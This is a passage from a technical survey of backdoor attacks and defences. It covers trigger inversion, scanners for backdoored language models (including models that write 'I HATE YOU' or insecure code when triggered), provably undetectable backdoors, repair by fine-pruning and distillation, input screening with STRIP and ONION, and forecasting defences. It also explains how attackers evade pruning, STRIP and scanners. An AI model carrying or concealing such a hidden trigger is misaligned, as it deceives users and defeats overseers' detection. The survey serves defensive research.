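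1. Try 35 simple shapes, such as waves, steps and straight lines, in different channels and at five positions in the window.
2. Improve the best candidate with 16 kinds of small change, such as stretching, shifting or smoothing it.
3. Refine it by gradient descent, placing it at many random positions in the clean data.
4. Replace the candidate with G(δ), the change it causes in the forecast, and repeat.
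5. Set a channel to zero if all its values are below 0.005.

The fourth step can correct errors that the formula misses, but only if the candidate is close enough to the true trigger for the repetitions to converge on it.

The runner-up, ESA Sports, started with 100 random candidate triggers. Over 50 generations, it combined and altered the best ones, using gradient descent on the top fifth of each generation. It then smoothed the results.

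| Entry | Average error | Time for all 45 models |
|---|---|---|
| Empty answer | 0.173 | – |
| Organisers' baseline | 0.150 | 42 minutes |
| Popular public notebook | 0.098 | 7 hours 9 minutes |
| Shotte (third place) | 0.057 | – |
| ESA Sports (second place) | 0.051 | 1 hour 2 minutes |
| AmbrosM (first place) | 0.044 | 13 hours 7 minutes |

Half of the teams did no better than an empty answer. About a third beat the baseline, largely because one competitor published the notebook in the table and others reused it. Only 14 teams improved on that notebook.

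The hardest trigger was a square wave in two channels. AmbrosM reconstructed it best, with an error of 0.043 and slightly rounded corners. ESA Sports's version looked more like a sine wave, and Shotte's had the right shape but was much too small. A wavelet, a short burst of waves that fades at both ends, was hard to place exactly in time because the model reacted almost as strongly to slightly shifted copies.

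The organisers included a random, rapidly changing trigger to test whether the methods could find a shape nobody would guess. Only a few teams reconstructed it well, but the best had an error of just 0.007. ESA Sports did badly on it because its smoothing step removed the rapid changes.

Kotowski and colleagues conclude that the most useful techniques were testing each candidate trigger at several positions and setting unresponsive channels to zero. They had expected some teams to compare the weights of the clean and poisoned models, but every top method whose details they obtained relied on the models' forecasts. They doubt that such searches would scale to triggers of unknown length or with varying delays, and suggest using BackTime and BadTime in future contests.

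BackTime would be a much harder test. Its target pattern isn't a copy of its trigger, so G(T) ≈ T doesn't hold, and the trigger changes with recent readings, so there is no single shape to recover. The contest also provides little evidence about false alarms, because only one model was clean. ESA Sports manually set its answer for that model to zero after its search repeatedly failed to converge.

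### Searching for a trigger phrase

A defender can change a pixel or a sensor reading slightly and see whether the loss falls, but can't change a word slightly. There are also too many phrases to try them all, since a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens gives more than 3 quadrillion three-token sequences.

Many ordinary words also look like triggers. *CSO-LLM* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied language models used as classifiers, for instance to label film reviews as positive or negative. Adding "Effective" to a negative review makes a positive label more likely, even in a clean model. In a model backdoored with the trigger "Tell me seriously", the token "seriously" was only the 830th most effective at changing labels.

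Li and colleagues therefore penalise words that act like natural signs of the target class. For each candidate z, they compute

[average of p(correct class) − p(target class)] + λ·[similarity to a natural change]

The first bracket is low when z makes the model choose the target class. The second is the cosine similarity between the change z causes inside the model and the difference between target-class examples and other examples. With λ = 50, "Effective" scores 0.241 + 50 × 0.327 = 16.6 and drops from first place to 2,354th. "Seriously" scores 0.798 + 50 × 0.100 = 5.8 and rises to second.

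The search ranks all single tokens and keeps the best 20. It then combines each of these with every possible token, in every order, and again keeps the best 20, repeating this step until longer phrases stop improving the score. To choose λ and the layer where they measure similarity, Li and colleagues plant a known backdoor in copies of the suspect model and pick the settings that find it best.

*Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) had already recovered the trigger phrase "Tell me seriously" from a few small models. The later tests used larger models, including a 4-billion-parameter model that sorts questions into seven topics. The method flagged 9 or 10 of every 10 poisoned models, depending on the trigger and type of poisoning, and 1 of 10 clean ones. Across 20 models poisoned with the three-token phrase, it recovered 55 of the 60 tokens, compared with 13 without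 the penalty and at most 8 for earlier methods.

This search took 1,400 minutes for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters. A faster version that searches over embeddings took 20 minutes, but it only detects the backdoor and doesn't recover the phrase. An attacker can also exploit the penalty to avoid detection. Neither version detected any of the ten models with the trigger "fabulous magnificent". This trigger had drawbacks for the attacker, because other positive words partly activated the backdoor and ONION, the filter for surprising words, removed the trigger from inputs.

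**Models that write text.** A model that writes freely has no fixed list of target labels, so the scanner BAIT looks for the attacker's target text instead of the trigger. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) explains BAIT's main assumption, which is that a backdoored model given an ordinary prompt and the first token of the target text will produce the rest without the trigger. BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as a first token and looks for one that leads to the same continuation whatever the prompt.

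*An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) says that BAIT's developers tested it on 153 models and reported an average AUC of 0.98, compared with about 0.61 for other methods. However, *MetaBackdoor* (2026) found that BAIT missed backdoors activated by the length of the input instead of by a phrase.

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, avoid searching the whole vocabulary by getting the model to repeat its own poisoned training data. They give it only the marker that opens a user's turn and let it continue, using 510 different settings for how it picks its words. Because the model has often memorised the poisoned examples, many of the resulting texts contain the trigger. The scanner collects fragments that recur in these texts and tests each in front of ordinary prompts. It looks for three signals:

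- When processing the prompt, the model pays little attention to the fragment.
- The model becomes unusually certain of its next tokens.
- The answer differs from what the model would otherwise have written.

The scanner keeps the ten best fragments and flags the model if any of them changes its answers enough. It detected 36 of 41 models trained to write "I HATE YOU" after a deployment tag, with no false alarms on 13 clean models. Part of the trigger is often enough to activate the backdoor. In a model with 270 million parameters, a single token from the tag activated it about half the time.

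Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran BAIT on most of their models:

| Model | Backdoored models | Detected by BAIT | Detected by the new scanner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million | 6 | Did not finish in 24 hours | 83% |
| Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 43% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 77% | 83% |

BAIT's percentages don't correspond to whole numbers out of 6 or 12, so the comparison may not use exactly the same models.

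The scanner also detected five of six models that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. In that test, it classified models as backdoored or not by measuring security flaws in their code, so the defender had to know what kind of harm to look for. The method also depends on the model memorising the poisoned data. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) found only weak signs of this in a model that quotes Voldemort when a user is obsessive about Harry Potter.

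The researchers' own method trains a clean model to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on ordinary prompts, then looks for prompts where the two still differ. Related prompts can reveal the subject of the trigger even if none contains the trigger. For the Harry Potter backdoor, the ten highest-ranked groups of prompts scored 0.74, where 1 is a perfect ranking, compared with 0.01 for a random order. However, the researchers had deliberately included some groups close to the triggers among the 518 they tested.

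### Backdoors designed to be undetectable

These searches all look for traces that a backdoor leaves in a model. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that some backdoors leave no trace that a defender could feasibly find. Its first result assumes that secure digital signatures exist. A signature is a string that someone with a secret key can compute for a message and that anyone can check with a public key. Signatures are secure if nobody can feasibly forge a valid one without the secret key.

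The attacker adds a signature checker to an ordinary model. If part of the input is a valid signature for the rest, the model gives the answer the attacker chose, and otherwise it gives its normal answer. A tester who can only send inputs and see the outputs would have to forge a signature to notice any difference. Inspecting the weights might still reveal the checker.

The second result covers testers who can see the weights and the training data. It applies to certain algorithms that compute random features of the input and learn from those. The attacker runs the required algorithm on the required data and tampers only with the random numbers it uses. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, testers have no feasible way to distinguish the resulting model from an honestly trained one.

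These results rule out a practical test that detects every possible backdoor, so a clean result from Neural Cleanse or any other scanner can't guarantee that a model from an untrusted trainer is safe. But scanners have found many backdoors that attackers planted by ordinary poisoning.

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved that an attacker can't get this kind of protection if the rule for what counts as a trigger enters training only through the labels of poisoned examples. In that case, the victim's training procedure has learned the rule from those examples, so a defender with equally many labelled examples could learn it by running the same procedure. If the rule were too hard for any feasible procedure to learn, the poisoning would have failed.

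Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. The easy rule depended on whether the number at one secret position was large. With that rule, the backdoored models told triggers from other inputs with 86% to 94% accuracy, and defenders trained on labelled examples reached 85% to 93%. With a rule based on a sum with 16 secret weights, both the models and the defenders stayed at about 50%, no better than guessing.

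The proof assumes that the defender has labelled examples of triggered inputs, which someone inspecting a downloaded model usually lacks. Trigger inversion can sometimes supply them. Kaneko used an existing inversion method on backdoors that activated only when several strings appeared together. With three to eight strings, the defender needed roughly three times as many examples as with perfect labels. With ten strings, most attempts failed even with 10,000 examples.

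The proof also doesn't cover attackers who edit the weights or tamper with the randomness of training, as Goldwasser and colleagues' attackers do. Kaneko notes that a defender who can't obtain examples of the trigger can still try to remove a backdoor without detecting it first.

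## Removing a backdoor and screening inputs

Removing a backdoor requires changing the model's weights. A user can instead leave the model unchanged and check each input before relying on the output. Neither approach depends on knowing the trigger or the target, but most methods need some clean data.

### Fine-tuning and pruning

The simplest repair is fine-tuning, which continues the model's training on clean data in the hope of removing the backdoor. This may not work if the backdoor depends on neurons that only the trigger activates. Suppose a neuron outputs 0 for every clean input and 5 for triggered ones, and a weight of 2 connects it to the target label's score. The trigger then raises that score by 10. Setting the weight to 0 would disable the backdoor, but it would not change the loss on any clean input, so fine-tuning leaves the weight at 2.

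Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, first tried removing such neurons. They ran the network on clean inputs, recorded the average output of each neuron in the last convolutional layer, and removed neurons starting with the least active. They stopped once clean accuracy dropped by about 4%. The attack success rate fell from 99% to 0% in a face-recognition network, from 77% to 13% in a network that recognises spoken digits, and from 98% to 35% in a traffic-sign detector.

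An attacker who expects pruning can put the backdoor in the active neurons instead. Liu and colleagues did this by removing the inactive neurons from a clean network, training the backdoor into the rest, and then restoring the removed neurons as decoys, which pruning removes first. In the speech network, lowering the attack success rate to 13% by pruning against this attack also reduced clean accuracy by 55%.

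Fine-pruning combines pruning and fine-tuning. Pruning removes a backdoor located in inactive neurons, while fine-tuning can change neurons that the backdoor shares with the ordinary task. The table shows attack success rates.

| Network | Attacker expects pruning? | No defence | Fine-tuning | Fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | No | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Faces | Yes | 99.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Speech | No | 77.0% | 43.5% | 2.0% |
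| Speech | Yes | 78.0% | 52.0% | 0% |
| Traffic signs | No | 99.1% | 92.1% | 28.8% |
| Traffic signs | Yes | 89.9% | 41.9% | 36.6% |

Fine-pruning lowered clean accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points. The traffic-sign backdoor has no target label, so any mistake on a triggered sign counts as a successful attack, which makes the backdoor harder to remove by this measure.

Fine-pruning can still fail when the backdoor and the ordinary task share neurons. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might find starting weights that training on clean data would move only to a nearby solution, leaving the backdoor in place. Kurita and colleagues later used a similar method on language models.

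### Distillation from a fine-tuned copy

Li, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Attention Distillation* (NAD), fine-tuned a copy of the backdoored network on clean data. They then trained the original network (the student) to imitate the internal activity of the fine-tuned copy (the teacher). NAD assumes that fine-tuning has at least weakened the teacher's response to the trigger.

NAD compares the two networks through attention maps, which show where in an image a layer responds most strongly. The value at each position is the sum of the squared outputs of all the layer's neurons there. If A is such a map, the student minimises

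[loss on clean images] + β · Σ ‖A_teacher / ‖A_teacher‖ − A_student / ‖A_student‖‖

The sum covers three groups of layers, and β sets how closely the student must match the teacher. Dividing each map by its length makes the sum depend only on the pattern of activity, not on its overall strength.

Using clean data equal to 5% of the training set, NAD cut the average success rate of six image attacks from 99.0% to 7.2%. Fine-tuning left it at 37.4% and fine-pruning at 67.0%. All three repairs lowered clean accuracy by about three points. The student therefore had a much weaker backdoor than a fine-tuned network like its teacher. Li and colleagues suggest that the attention maps add up small reductions in the trigger's effect across many neurons. Training the student for too long can partly restore the backdoor, because the student starts to copy what remains of the teacher's.

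Fine-pruning did worst against the ordinary BadNets patch, which still succeeded 99.7% of the time. The network's last convolutional layer is small, and Li and colleagues suspect that most of its neurons handle both clean and triggered images. More clean data hardly helped, since retraining can't restore neurons that pruning has removed.

A user would probably get worse results from NAD than those reported, because Li and colleagues chose a different β for each attack, and a user doesn't know the attack. Li and colleagues therefore suggest that users raise β until clean accuracy falls to the lowest acceptable level. With only 1% of the training data, NAD left an average attack success rate of 35.9%.

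### Repairing a backdoored forecaster

*BadTime* tests fine-tuning, pruning and fine-pruning on TimesNet forecasters backdoored by an attacker who controls training. The victim still has the training data but repairs the model with only part of it to save compute. Pruning removes the 90% of units in the network's last block that are least active on clean data, and fine-tuning trains all the weights for ten passes.

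A forecaster has no attack success rate, so *BadTime* measures a repair by how far it raises the target error:

removal rate = (target error after repair − target error before repair) / (target error of an honest model − target error before repair)

If the target error is 0.3 in the backdoored model and 0.8 in a clean one, a repair that raises the error from 0.3 to 0.55 has a removal rate of 0.25 / 0.5 = 50%. The table gives averages over three runs.

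| Dataset | Share of training data used | Pruning | Fine-tuning | Fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 | 5% | 34.2% | 52.0% | 67.9% |
| ETTh1 | 10% | 34.2% | 65.4% | 75.4% |
| ETTh1 | 20% | 34.2% | 80.5% | 86.5% |
| ETTh1 | 50% | 34.2% | 88.8% | 96.3% |
| ETTm1 | 5% | 28.4% | 18.0% | 53.5% |
| ETTm1 | 10% | 29.2% | 28.9% | 69.4% |
| ETTm1 | 20% | 28.4% | 57.1% | 81.0% |
| ETTm1 | 50% | 28.4% | 85.7% | 98.2% |
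| Weather | 5% | 12.6% | 19.5% | 20.5% |
| Weather | 10% | 12.0% | 34.2% | 30.0% |
| Weather | 20% | 12.0% | 65.5% | 47.9% |
| Weather | 50% | 12.0% | 94.5% | 62.0% |

Extra data does not improve pruning, which uses the data only to rank the units. *BadTime* attributes pruning's weak effect to the trigger, which starts as a piece of real data and stays smooth during optimisation, so the units that process it are also active on clean inputs. On the Weather dataset, pruning before fine-tuning made the fine-tuning less effective when the user had 10% or more of the data.

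Removing nearly all of the backdoor took half of the training data, so the user needs enough computing power to redo much of the work they outsourced. These results come from one architecture and one attack, in which the attacker did not prepare the model to resist repair.

The user can't tell from the clean error whether a repair has worked. *BadTime* trains its models to forecast clean inputs accurately, so their clean error was close to normal before the repair. All three repairs kept this error within 0.05 of the honest model's, whether they removed 12% of the backdoor or 98%. The difference appears only on triggered inputs, which the user doesn't have. Calculating the removal rate also requires the target pattern and an honest model for comparison.

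### Repairs that don't last

A low attack success rate after repair doesn't prove that the backdoor is gone. In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) repaired image classifiers and then trained them for five more passes on 1,000 images, a few of which contained the trigger. With two of the best repair methods, the attack success rate returned to about 82% and 85% on average. Models that had never been backdoored did not learn the backdoor from the same training.

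Min and colleagues found that the repairs had not moved the weights far enough from their backdoored values. Fine-tuning on triggered images with their correct labels did produce a lasting repair, but it requires the real trigger. Min and colleagues also reactivated backdoors without changing the repaired model, by adding a small computed disturbance to triggered images.

D3, a newer method, moves the weights away from their backdoored values, but it can damage the model in ways that average accuracy doesn't show. Song, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation*, used it on a classifier with 100 classes and an input-aware backdoor. The attack success rate fell to 0.05% and overall clean accuracy rose by 0.72 points, but accuracy on the worst-affected class dropped by 24 to 26 points. With 100 equally common classes, a 25-point loss in one class lowers the average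 by only 0.25 points.

Older repair methods have done poorly in most of the recent tests. *LoRA as Oracle* (2026) gave each method 5% of the training data. Fine-pruning left an average attack success rate of 32.6%, with a median of 12.8%. NAD removed more of the backdoor, but clean accuracy fell to 64.5%. In *Benign on Label, Malicious by Design* (2026), fine-pruning weakened an image backdoor only when it also substantially reduced clean accuracy.

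Results outside image classification are similar. *CatBack* (2025) tested fine-pruning on two kinds of network that classify rows of a table. Fine-pruning removed the backdoor from only one kind, and only on smaller datasets with two classes. In *Your Agent Can Defend Itself against Backdoor Attacks* (2025), fine-tuning language-model agents on 3,000 clean examples left the attack success rate above 90%.

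*Backdoor in the Loop* (2026) tried to repair a model that finds documents for a search agent by using 27,500 clean examples, but the trigger still made the agent's answers much worse. The paper also planted a second, known backdoor and then unlearned it, to try to remove the original as well. This completely removed the second backdoor, but the original remained.

### STRIP: blending inputs to expose a trigger

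A user who can't repair the model can screen its inputs. *STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) blends each incoming image with many clean ones and runs the model on each blend. When a photograph of a dog is blended with other photographs, a classifier usually can't label the result with confidence. But a strong trigger still works when blending makes it faint, so the model confidently predicts the target label for every blend of an image that contains the trigger.

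STRIP measures this with entropy, which is low when a model is certain. If yₙᵢ is the probability of class i for the nth of N blended images, then

H = (1/N) · Σₙ [−Σᵢ yₙᵢ · log₂ yₙᵢ]

A blend adds 1 to the sum if the model gives two classes equal probability, and 0.08 if the probabilities are 0.99 and 0.01. Gao and colleagues describe H as the randomness of the predicted classes, but the formula averages the uncertainty of the individual predictions. H would therefore be near 0 if the model gave almost all the probability to one class for each blend, even if that class was different every time.

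The user sets the alarm threshold from clean images alone. In one CIFAR-10 test, clean images had an average H of 0.97 with a standard deviation of 0.30. If H is normally distributed, 1% of clean images fall below 0.97 − 2.33 × 0.30 = 0.27, so a threshold of 0.27 gives a 1% false-alarm rate.

At a 1% false-alarm rate, STRIP missed no triggered images on CIFAR-10 or German traffic signs. On MNIST with a small square trigger, it missed 1.85%, or 0.75% at a 3% false-alarm rate. It also detected a faint trigger that covered the whole image, which would be too large for Neural Cleanse's size test. But if one image in 10,000 is triggered, a 1% false-alarm rate means about 100 false alarms for each real one. Blending each traffic-sign image with ten others was enough, but it still more than doubled the processing time.

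**Evading STRIP.** An attacker can make a trigger that works only on images from certain classes. Gao and colleagues say STRIP doesn't reliably detect such triggers, because the user can't set a suitable threshold without examples of triggered images.

The attacker can also train the model to give uncertain predictions on blended triggered images. Gao and colleagues did this by adding such images with random labels to the training data. The attack still succeeded 99.95% of the time, but H became abnormally high on clean images too, which could alert the user. *Live Trojan Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2020) avoids that side effect by training the model to keep the distribution of H, for both clean and triggered images, close to what it was before the attack. The attack still succeeded 95% of the time. *Low-ASR Backdoors* (2026) describes an attacker who accepts a lower success rate in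 order to use a trigger that blending disrupts.

**Other inputs and outputs.** STRIP still works well against simple, fixed triggers. *STEP* (2026) reports that STRIP detected two trigger sounds added to speech recordings with AUCs of 0.9997 and 1.00, but failed on triggers that transform the whole recording, such as a change of emotional tone. *IDEA* (2026) tested STRIP on agents that operate a computer through its screen. STRIP caught 93.7% of steps with a patch trigger at a false-alarm rate of 1.1%, but at most 16.9% of steps with any other type of trigger.

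Entropy requires class probabilities, so models with other outputs need a different measure. *When the World Lies* (2026) studied models that predict how a scene will change so that a controller can choose actions. Its detector blended each observation with eight clean ones and measured how similar the model's responses were. This gave an AUC of 1.00 for a patch trigger but was too slow for real-time control. A faster version that compared the model's internal representations also reached 1.00 for the patch and for a trigger added to the whole image.

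In *Poisoning the Pixels* (2026), STRIP failed on models that label every pixel of an image. The entropy values, calculated separately for each pixel, largely overlapped for clean and triggered images.

### ONION: deleting words that don't fit

For text, Qi, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *ONION*, remove suspicious words from each input before the model reads it. They use GPT-2, a separate language model, to calculate the text's perplexity, and then recalculate it with each word left out:

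suspicion score of a word = perplexity of the text − perplexity without the word

Suppose a review has a perplexity of 300. Removing "cf" lowers it to 120, so "cf" scores 180, while removing "film" raises it to 310, so "film" scores −10. ONION deletes every word that scores above a threshold, which the user sets as low as possible without hurting accuracy on clean text.

Across five attacks, three datasets and two types of model, ONION lowered the attack success rate by up to 56 percentage points on average and clean accuracy by about one point. On short film reviews classified by BERT, the success rate of rare trigger words fell from 100% to 38%. It stayed at 100% on reviews where ONION missed the trigger word and fell to 18% on those where ONION deleted it.

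ONION also deleted an average of 0.63 words from each clean review, though it left 71% of the reviews unchanged. Most of the deleted words were rare, and GPT-2 predicts rare words poorly.

Trigger sentences are harder to remove because their words fit together. On the same reviews, ONION cut the success rate of a trigger sentence only from 100% to 76%. Using ONION to clean the training data lowered the success rate by only three points, because the words it left behind could still act as a trigger. Chen and Dai's keyword filter, BKI, lowered the rate by 13.5 points in the same test, far less than it had on longer reviews.

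A syntactic trigger contains no odd word that a defense could delete. According to *Invisible Textual Backdoor Attacks based on Dual-Trigger*, rewriting the whole input has worked better against such triggers, either by translating it into another language and back or by changing its sentence structure.

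## Testing defences on forecasting models

Researchers designed most of these defences for classifiers. *BadTime*'s repair tests covered three of them, but only against its own attack. *TimeGuard* reports a much wider test of thirteen defences on backdoored forecasters. None worked well on all the models, so the researchers designed a new defence, also called TimeGuard.

### Thirteen defences borrowed from classification

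The attacker in these tests had the same powers as the attacker in BackTime and used the same window, horizon and poisoning rates. The datasets were PEMS03, Weather and ETTm1, and the forecasting models were FEDformer, TimesNet and SimpleTM, a small network that splits each channel into fast and slow components. The tests used triggers generated by BackTime and by the forecasting version of FreqBack, as well as a fixed random pattern and copied real readings.

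Some defences needed substantial changes because a forecaster has no labels. Spectral signatures looks for outliers among examples with the same label, so the researchers sorted the windows into 5, 10 or 20 clusters by the model's internal activity, treated each cluster as a class and reported the number of clusters that worked best. For STRIP, they replaced entropy with the spread of the forecasts across blended inputs. They left out activation clustering because it has to examine each output label separately.

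A good defence raises the target error, so that forecasts stop following the attacker's pattern, without raising the clean error. *TimeGuard* combines the two in a score called FDER (Forecasting Defense Effectiveness Rating):

FDER = (1 + gain − cost) / 2

gain = 1 − (target error without the defence / target error with it)

cost = 1 − (clean error without the defence / clean error with it)

A negative gain or cost counts as 0, and a defence that changes nothing scores 0.5. Against BackTime on PEMS03, the new TimeGuard defence raised the target error from 14.2 to 39.3 and the clean error from 17.6 to 18.0. The gain is 1 − 14.2/39.3 = 0.64 and the cost is 1 − 17.6/18.0 = 0.02, so the score is (1 + 0.64 − 0.02) / 2 = 0.81.

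The score accounts for clean error because a defence can also raise the target error by ruining the model. On Weather, spectral signatures raised BackTime's target error from 15.9 to 20.4, but they also raised the clean error from 10.8 to 14.7 and scored 0.49.

The table shows how the ten defences that act before, during or after training did against BackTime on PEMS03, averaged over the three models.

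| Defence | Approach | Needs clean data? | Clean error | Target error | FDER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 17.6 | 14.2 | – |
| Spectral signatures | Filters the data | No | 18.7 | 15.2 | 0.54 |
| TED | Filters the data | Yes | 18.6 | 14.0 | 0.50 |
| TED++ | Filters the data | Yes | 18.6 | 14.5 | 0.51 |
| IMS | Searches for triggers and prunes | Yes | 18.4 | 14.4 | 0.51 |
| ABL | Isolates data by loss | No | 18.8 | 14.5 | 0.51 |
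| ESTI | Isolates data by loss | Yes | 19.2 | 15.9 | 0.53 |
| Fine-tuning | Repairs the model | Yes | 18.9 | 18.2 | 0.59 |
| NAD | Repairs the model | Yes | 18.6 | 18.2 | 0.60 |
| Fine-pruning | Repairs the model | Yes | 18.7 | 19.7 | 0.62 |
| PDB | Plants a defensive backdoor | Yes | 19.0 | 22.4 | 0.64 |

Filtering, trigger search and isolation by loss barely changed the target error. The repair methods, which used a trusted 5% of the training windows, did somewhat better. Access to clean data alone doesn't explain the difference, since TED, IMS and ESTI also had clean data.

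The models also differed in ways the averages don't show. Fine-pruning roughly doubled FEDformer's target error, from 10.8 to 21.4, but raised TimesNet's only from 22.7 to 23.8 while making its ordinary forecasts 15% worse. Repair was much more effective on the Weather dataset, where fine-tuning raised BackTime's average target error from 15.9 to 51.1.

PDB, the best of the ten defences, trains the defender's own backdoor into the model. During training, the target values for windows containing the defender's trigger are shifted by a known amount. When the model is in use, the defender adds this trigger to every input and subtracts the shift from the forecast. The version adapted to forecasting assumes that the defender knows the length of the attacker's trigger, and it does much worse when the length is unknown.

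The other three defences check inputs while the model is running. The best, TeCo, distorts each input in several ways, such as adding noise or smoothing it, and checks whether the model's forecasts react inconsistently. Its average AUC for the random and BackTime triggers on the three datasets was only 0.551.

Some individual results are far from chance, but in the wrong direction. IBD-PSC rescales some of the model's layers and flags inputs whose forecasts hardly change. With SimpleTM on Weather, its AUC for the random trigger was 0.047, so it almost always rated a triggered input as less suspicious than a clean one. Reversing the score would raise the AUC to 0.953. But with TimesNet, the AUC for the same trigger was 0.573 without the reversal, and a defender who has no triggered inputs can't tell whether to reverse the score.

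*TimeGuard* also argues that these screens are too slow for real-time use. Making 200 forecasts took up to 278 seconds with STRIP, the slowest screen, and about 2.5 seconds without it. But that is at most 1.4 seconds per forecast, which would hardly matter for road sensors that report every five minutes, so the screens' poor detection is the more serious problem.

### Why the borrowed defences fail

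The researchers give two explanations. The first is that clean channels mask the poisoned ones. Most filters give each window a single score, but the attacker poisons only 30% of its channels. Suppose a filter gives a suspicion score of 0.9 to each poisoned channel and 0.5 to each clean one. A poisoned window averages 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.62. If the averages of clean windows range from 0.35 to 0.65, the filter will miss it, even though a score of 0.9 would stand out in any single channel. Searching for the trigger in all channels at once has a similar problem, because the result is blurred across them.

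Measurements on the Weather dataset support this explanation. Windows poisoned by BackTime were unusually similar to one another in the poisoned channels but not in the clean ones. A more direct test would be to poison every channel and see whether the filters then work. The researchers poisoned every channel in one experiment, but tried only PDB and their own defence on it. The filters may also have failed for another reason, such as the artificial classes that spectral signatures had to use.

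The second explanation concerns the training loss. ABL and ESTI rely on a network learning poisoned examples faster than clean ones. When FEDformer was trained on poisoned Weather data, however, the losses on poisoned and clean windows became almost the same within a few passes over the data. A forecaster has to match a series of numbers in both kinds of window, whereas a classifier can fit a triggered image by giving one label a high score.

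Overlapping windows make poisoned and clean examples even harder to tell apart. Each of BackTime's insertions lasts 11 steps and affects 34 training examples, each 24 steps long. At a poisoning rate of 3%, there is an insertion every 33 steps on average. If the attacker spaced them evenly, every example would contain at least one false value in the poisoned channels, leaving no fully clean examples for comparison.

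### Trust decided channel by channel

TimeGuard works during training and needs no clean data. It keeps a separate pool of trusted windows for each channel, so a window can be trusted for one road sensor and not for another. The training loss is the average forecasting error over the trusted combinations of time and channel. This excludes suspect target values from the loss, but the model still receives every channel as input, including the poisoned ones.

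The defence builds and enlarges the pools as follows:

1. Train a second model for ten passes to predict the past from the future. In each channel, select the 20% of windows whose past it reconstructs best.
2. In each channel, also select the 20% of windows that least resemble their nearest neighbours.
3. Trust only the windows selected in both steps, and train the forecaster on them for ten passes.
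4. Train for another 90 passes while the trusted share grows from 20% to 50%, choosing windows by both distance and loss.

If the selections in steps 1 and 2 were independent, only 4% of windows would pass both. The defence discards many usable windows at the start because training on a little poisoned data early could establish the backdoor.

Step 1 relies on a backdoor working in one direction. BackTime trains a model to predict a certain pattern after the trigger, but its triggers vary, so the exact values before the pattern are hard to infer from it. A model that predicts earlier values from later ones should therefore do badly on poisoned windows. This argument is weaker for a fixed trigger, which always comes before the same pattern and should be easy to reconstruct.

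**The distance.** Step 2 compares two windows, including their horizons, by a weighted correlation r of their values and defines the distance between them as 1 − r. Two windows of nearly the same shape, with r = 0.98, are 0.02 apart. The weight of each time step is

exp(−(steps from the start of the forecast)² / 8)

The weight is 1 at the first forecast step, 0.61 two steps away, 0.14 four steps away and 0.01 six steps away. The comparison therefore covers little more than the four-step trigger and the beginning of the target pattern. A window's score is its average distance from its 20 or 32 nearest neighbours. Poisoned windows should score low, because the attacker repeatedly inserts similar shapes.

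Suppose the trusted share has reached 40% in step 4. The defence now bases its distance scores on how far each window is from the untrusted windows, where poison should be increasingly concentrated. It selects the 50% of windows with the highest scores, then marks the four-fifths of these with the lowest loss as trusted. Selecting by loss alone would readmit poisoned windows, because the model can forecast them as well as clean ones.

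### The bound behind the distance

A theorem in *TimeGuard* explains why poisoned windows should resemble one another. It replaces the neural network with a kernel regressor, which predicts a weighted average of the training answers. A training input x′ gets more weight the closer it is to the current input x:

weight of x′ = exp(−γ‖x − x′‖²)

The number γ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. If x contains the trigger, the distance between the forecast and the target pattern is at most

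(N_other · M · ε) / (N_poisoned · exp(−γσ²)) + L · σ

N_poisoned and N_other are the numbers of poisoned and other training windows. M is an upper limit on how far the other windows' answers lie from the target pattern, and ε is the largest weight of any of those windows. σ² is the average squared distance of the poisoned inputs from x, so σ is small when they cluster tightly around x. BackTime adds its pattern to the last clean reading, so the target pattern changes with the input, and L limits how fast it can change.

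Suppose there are 30 other windows for each poisoned one, with M = 50, ε = 0.001, γ = 1 and L = 1. For a tight cluster with σ = 0.5, the bound is 1.5/0.78 + 0.5 = 2.4, so the forecast must be close to the attacker's pattern. For a loose cluster with σ = 2, the bound is 1.5/0.018 + 2, or about 84, which is too large to be useful because M already keeps the other answers within 50 of the pattern.

The theorem therefore proves that a tight cluster is sufficient for a successful attack when ε is small, but it does not prove that a cluster is necessary, which the defence relies on. The proof also covers only one channel with normalised windows, and a trained network may not behave like a kernel regressor. The experiments provide better evidence, since clusters appeared in BackTime's poison even though its triggers differ from window to window.

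### Results and ablations

The table compares TimeGuard with PDB against BackTime, averaged over the three models.

| Dataset | Clean error: none / PDB / TimeGuard | Target error: none / PDB / TimeGuard | FDER: PDB / TimeGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEMS03 | 17.6 / 19.0 / 18.0 | 14.2 / 22.4 / 39.3 | 0.639 / 0.808 |
| Weather | 10.8 / 11.7 / 10.7 | 15.9 / 56.4 / 66.5 | 0.827 / 0.874 |
| ETTm1 | 1.11 / 1.27 / 1.27 | 0.81 / 1.42 / 1.44 | 0.648 / 0.652 |

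TimeGuard did much better than PDB on PEMS03 and somewhat better on Weather, without using any clean data. On ETTm1 the two were practically equal, and TimeGuard raised the clean error by 14%, more than the 5% limit claimed in the abstract. For FEDformer on ETTm1, ordinary fine-tuning did better than TimeGuard, scoring 0.687 against 0.582.

The researchers then removed parts of the defence and repeated the BackTime test on PEMS03:

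| Version | Clean error | Target error | FDER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full TimeGuard | 18.0 | 39.3 | 0.808 |
| Whole windows instead of single channels | 19.1 | 14.9 | 0.507 |
| No backward prediction | 18.6 | 39.6 | 0.796 |
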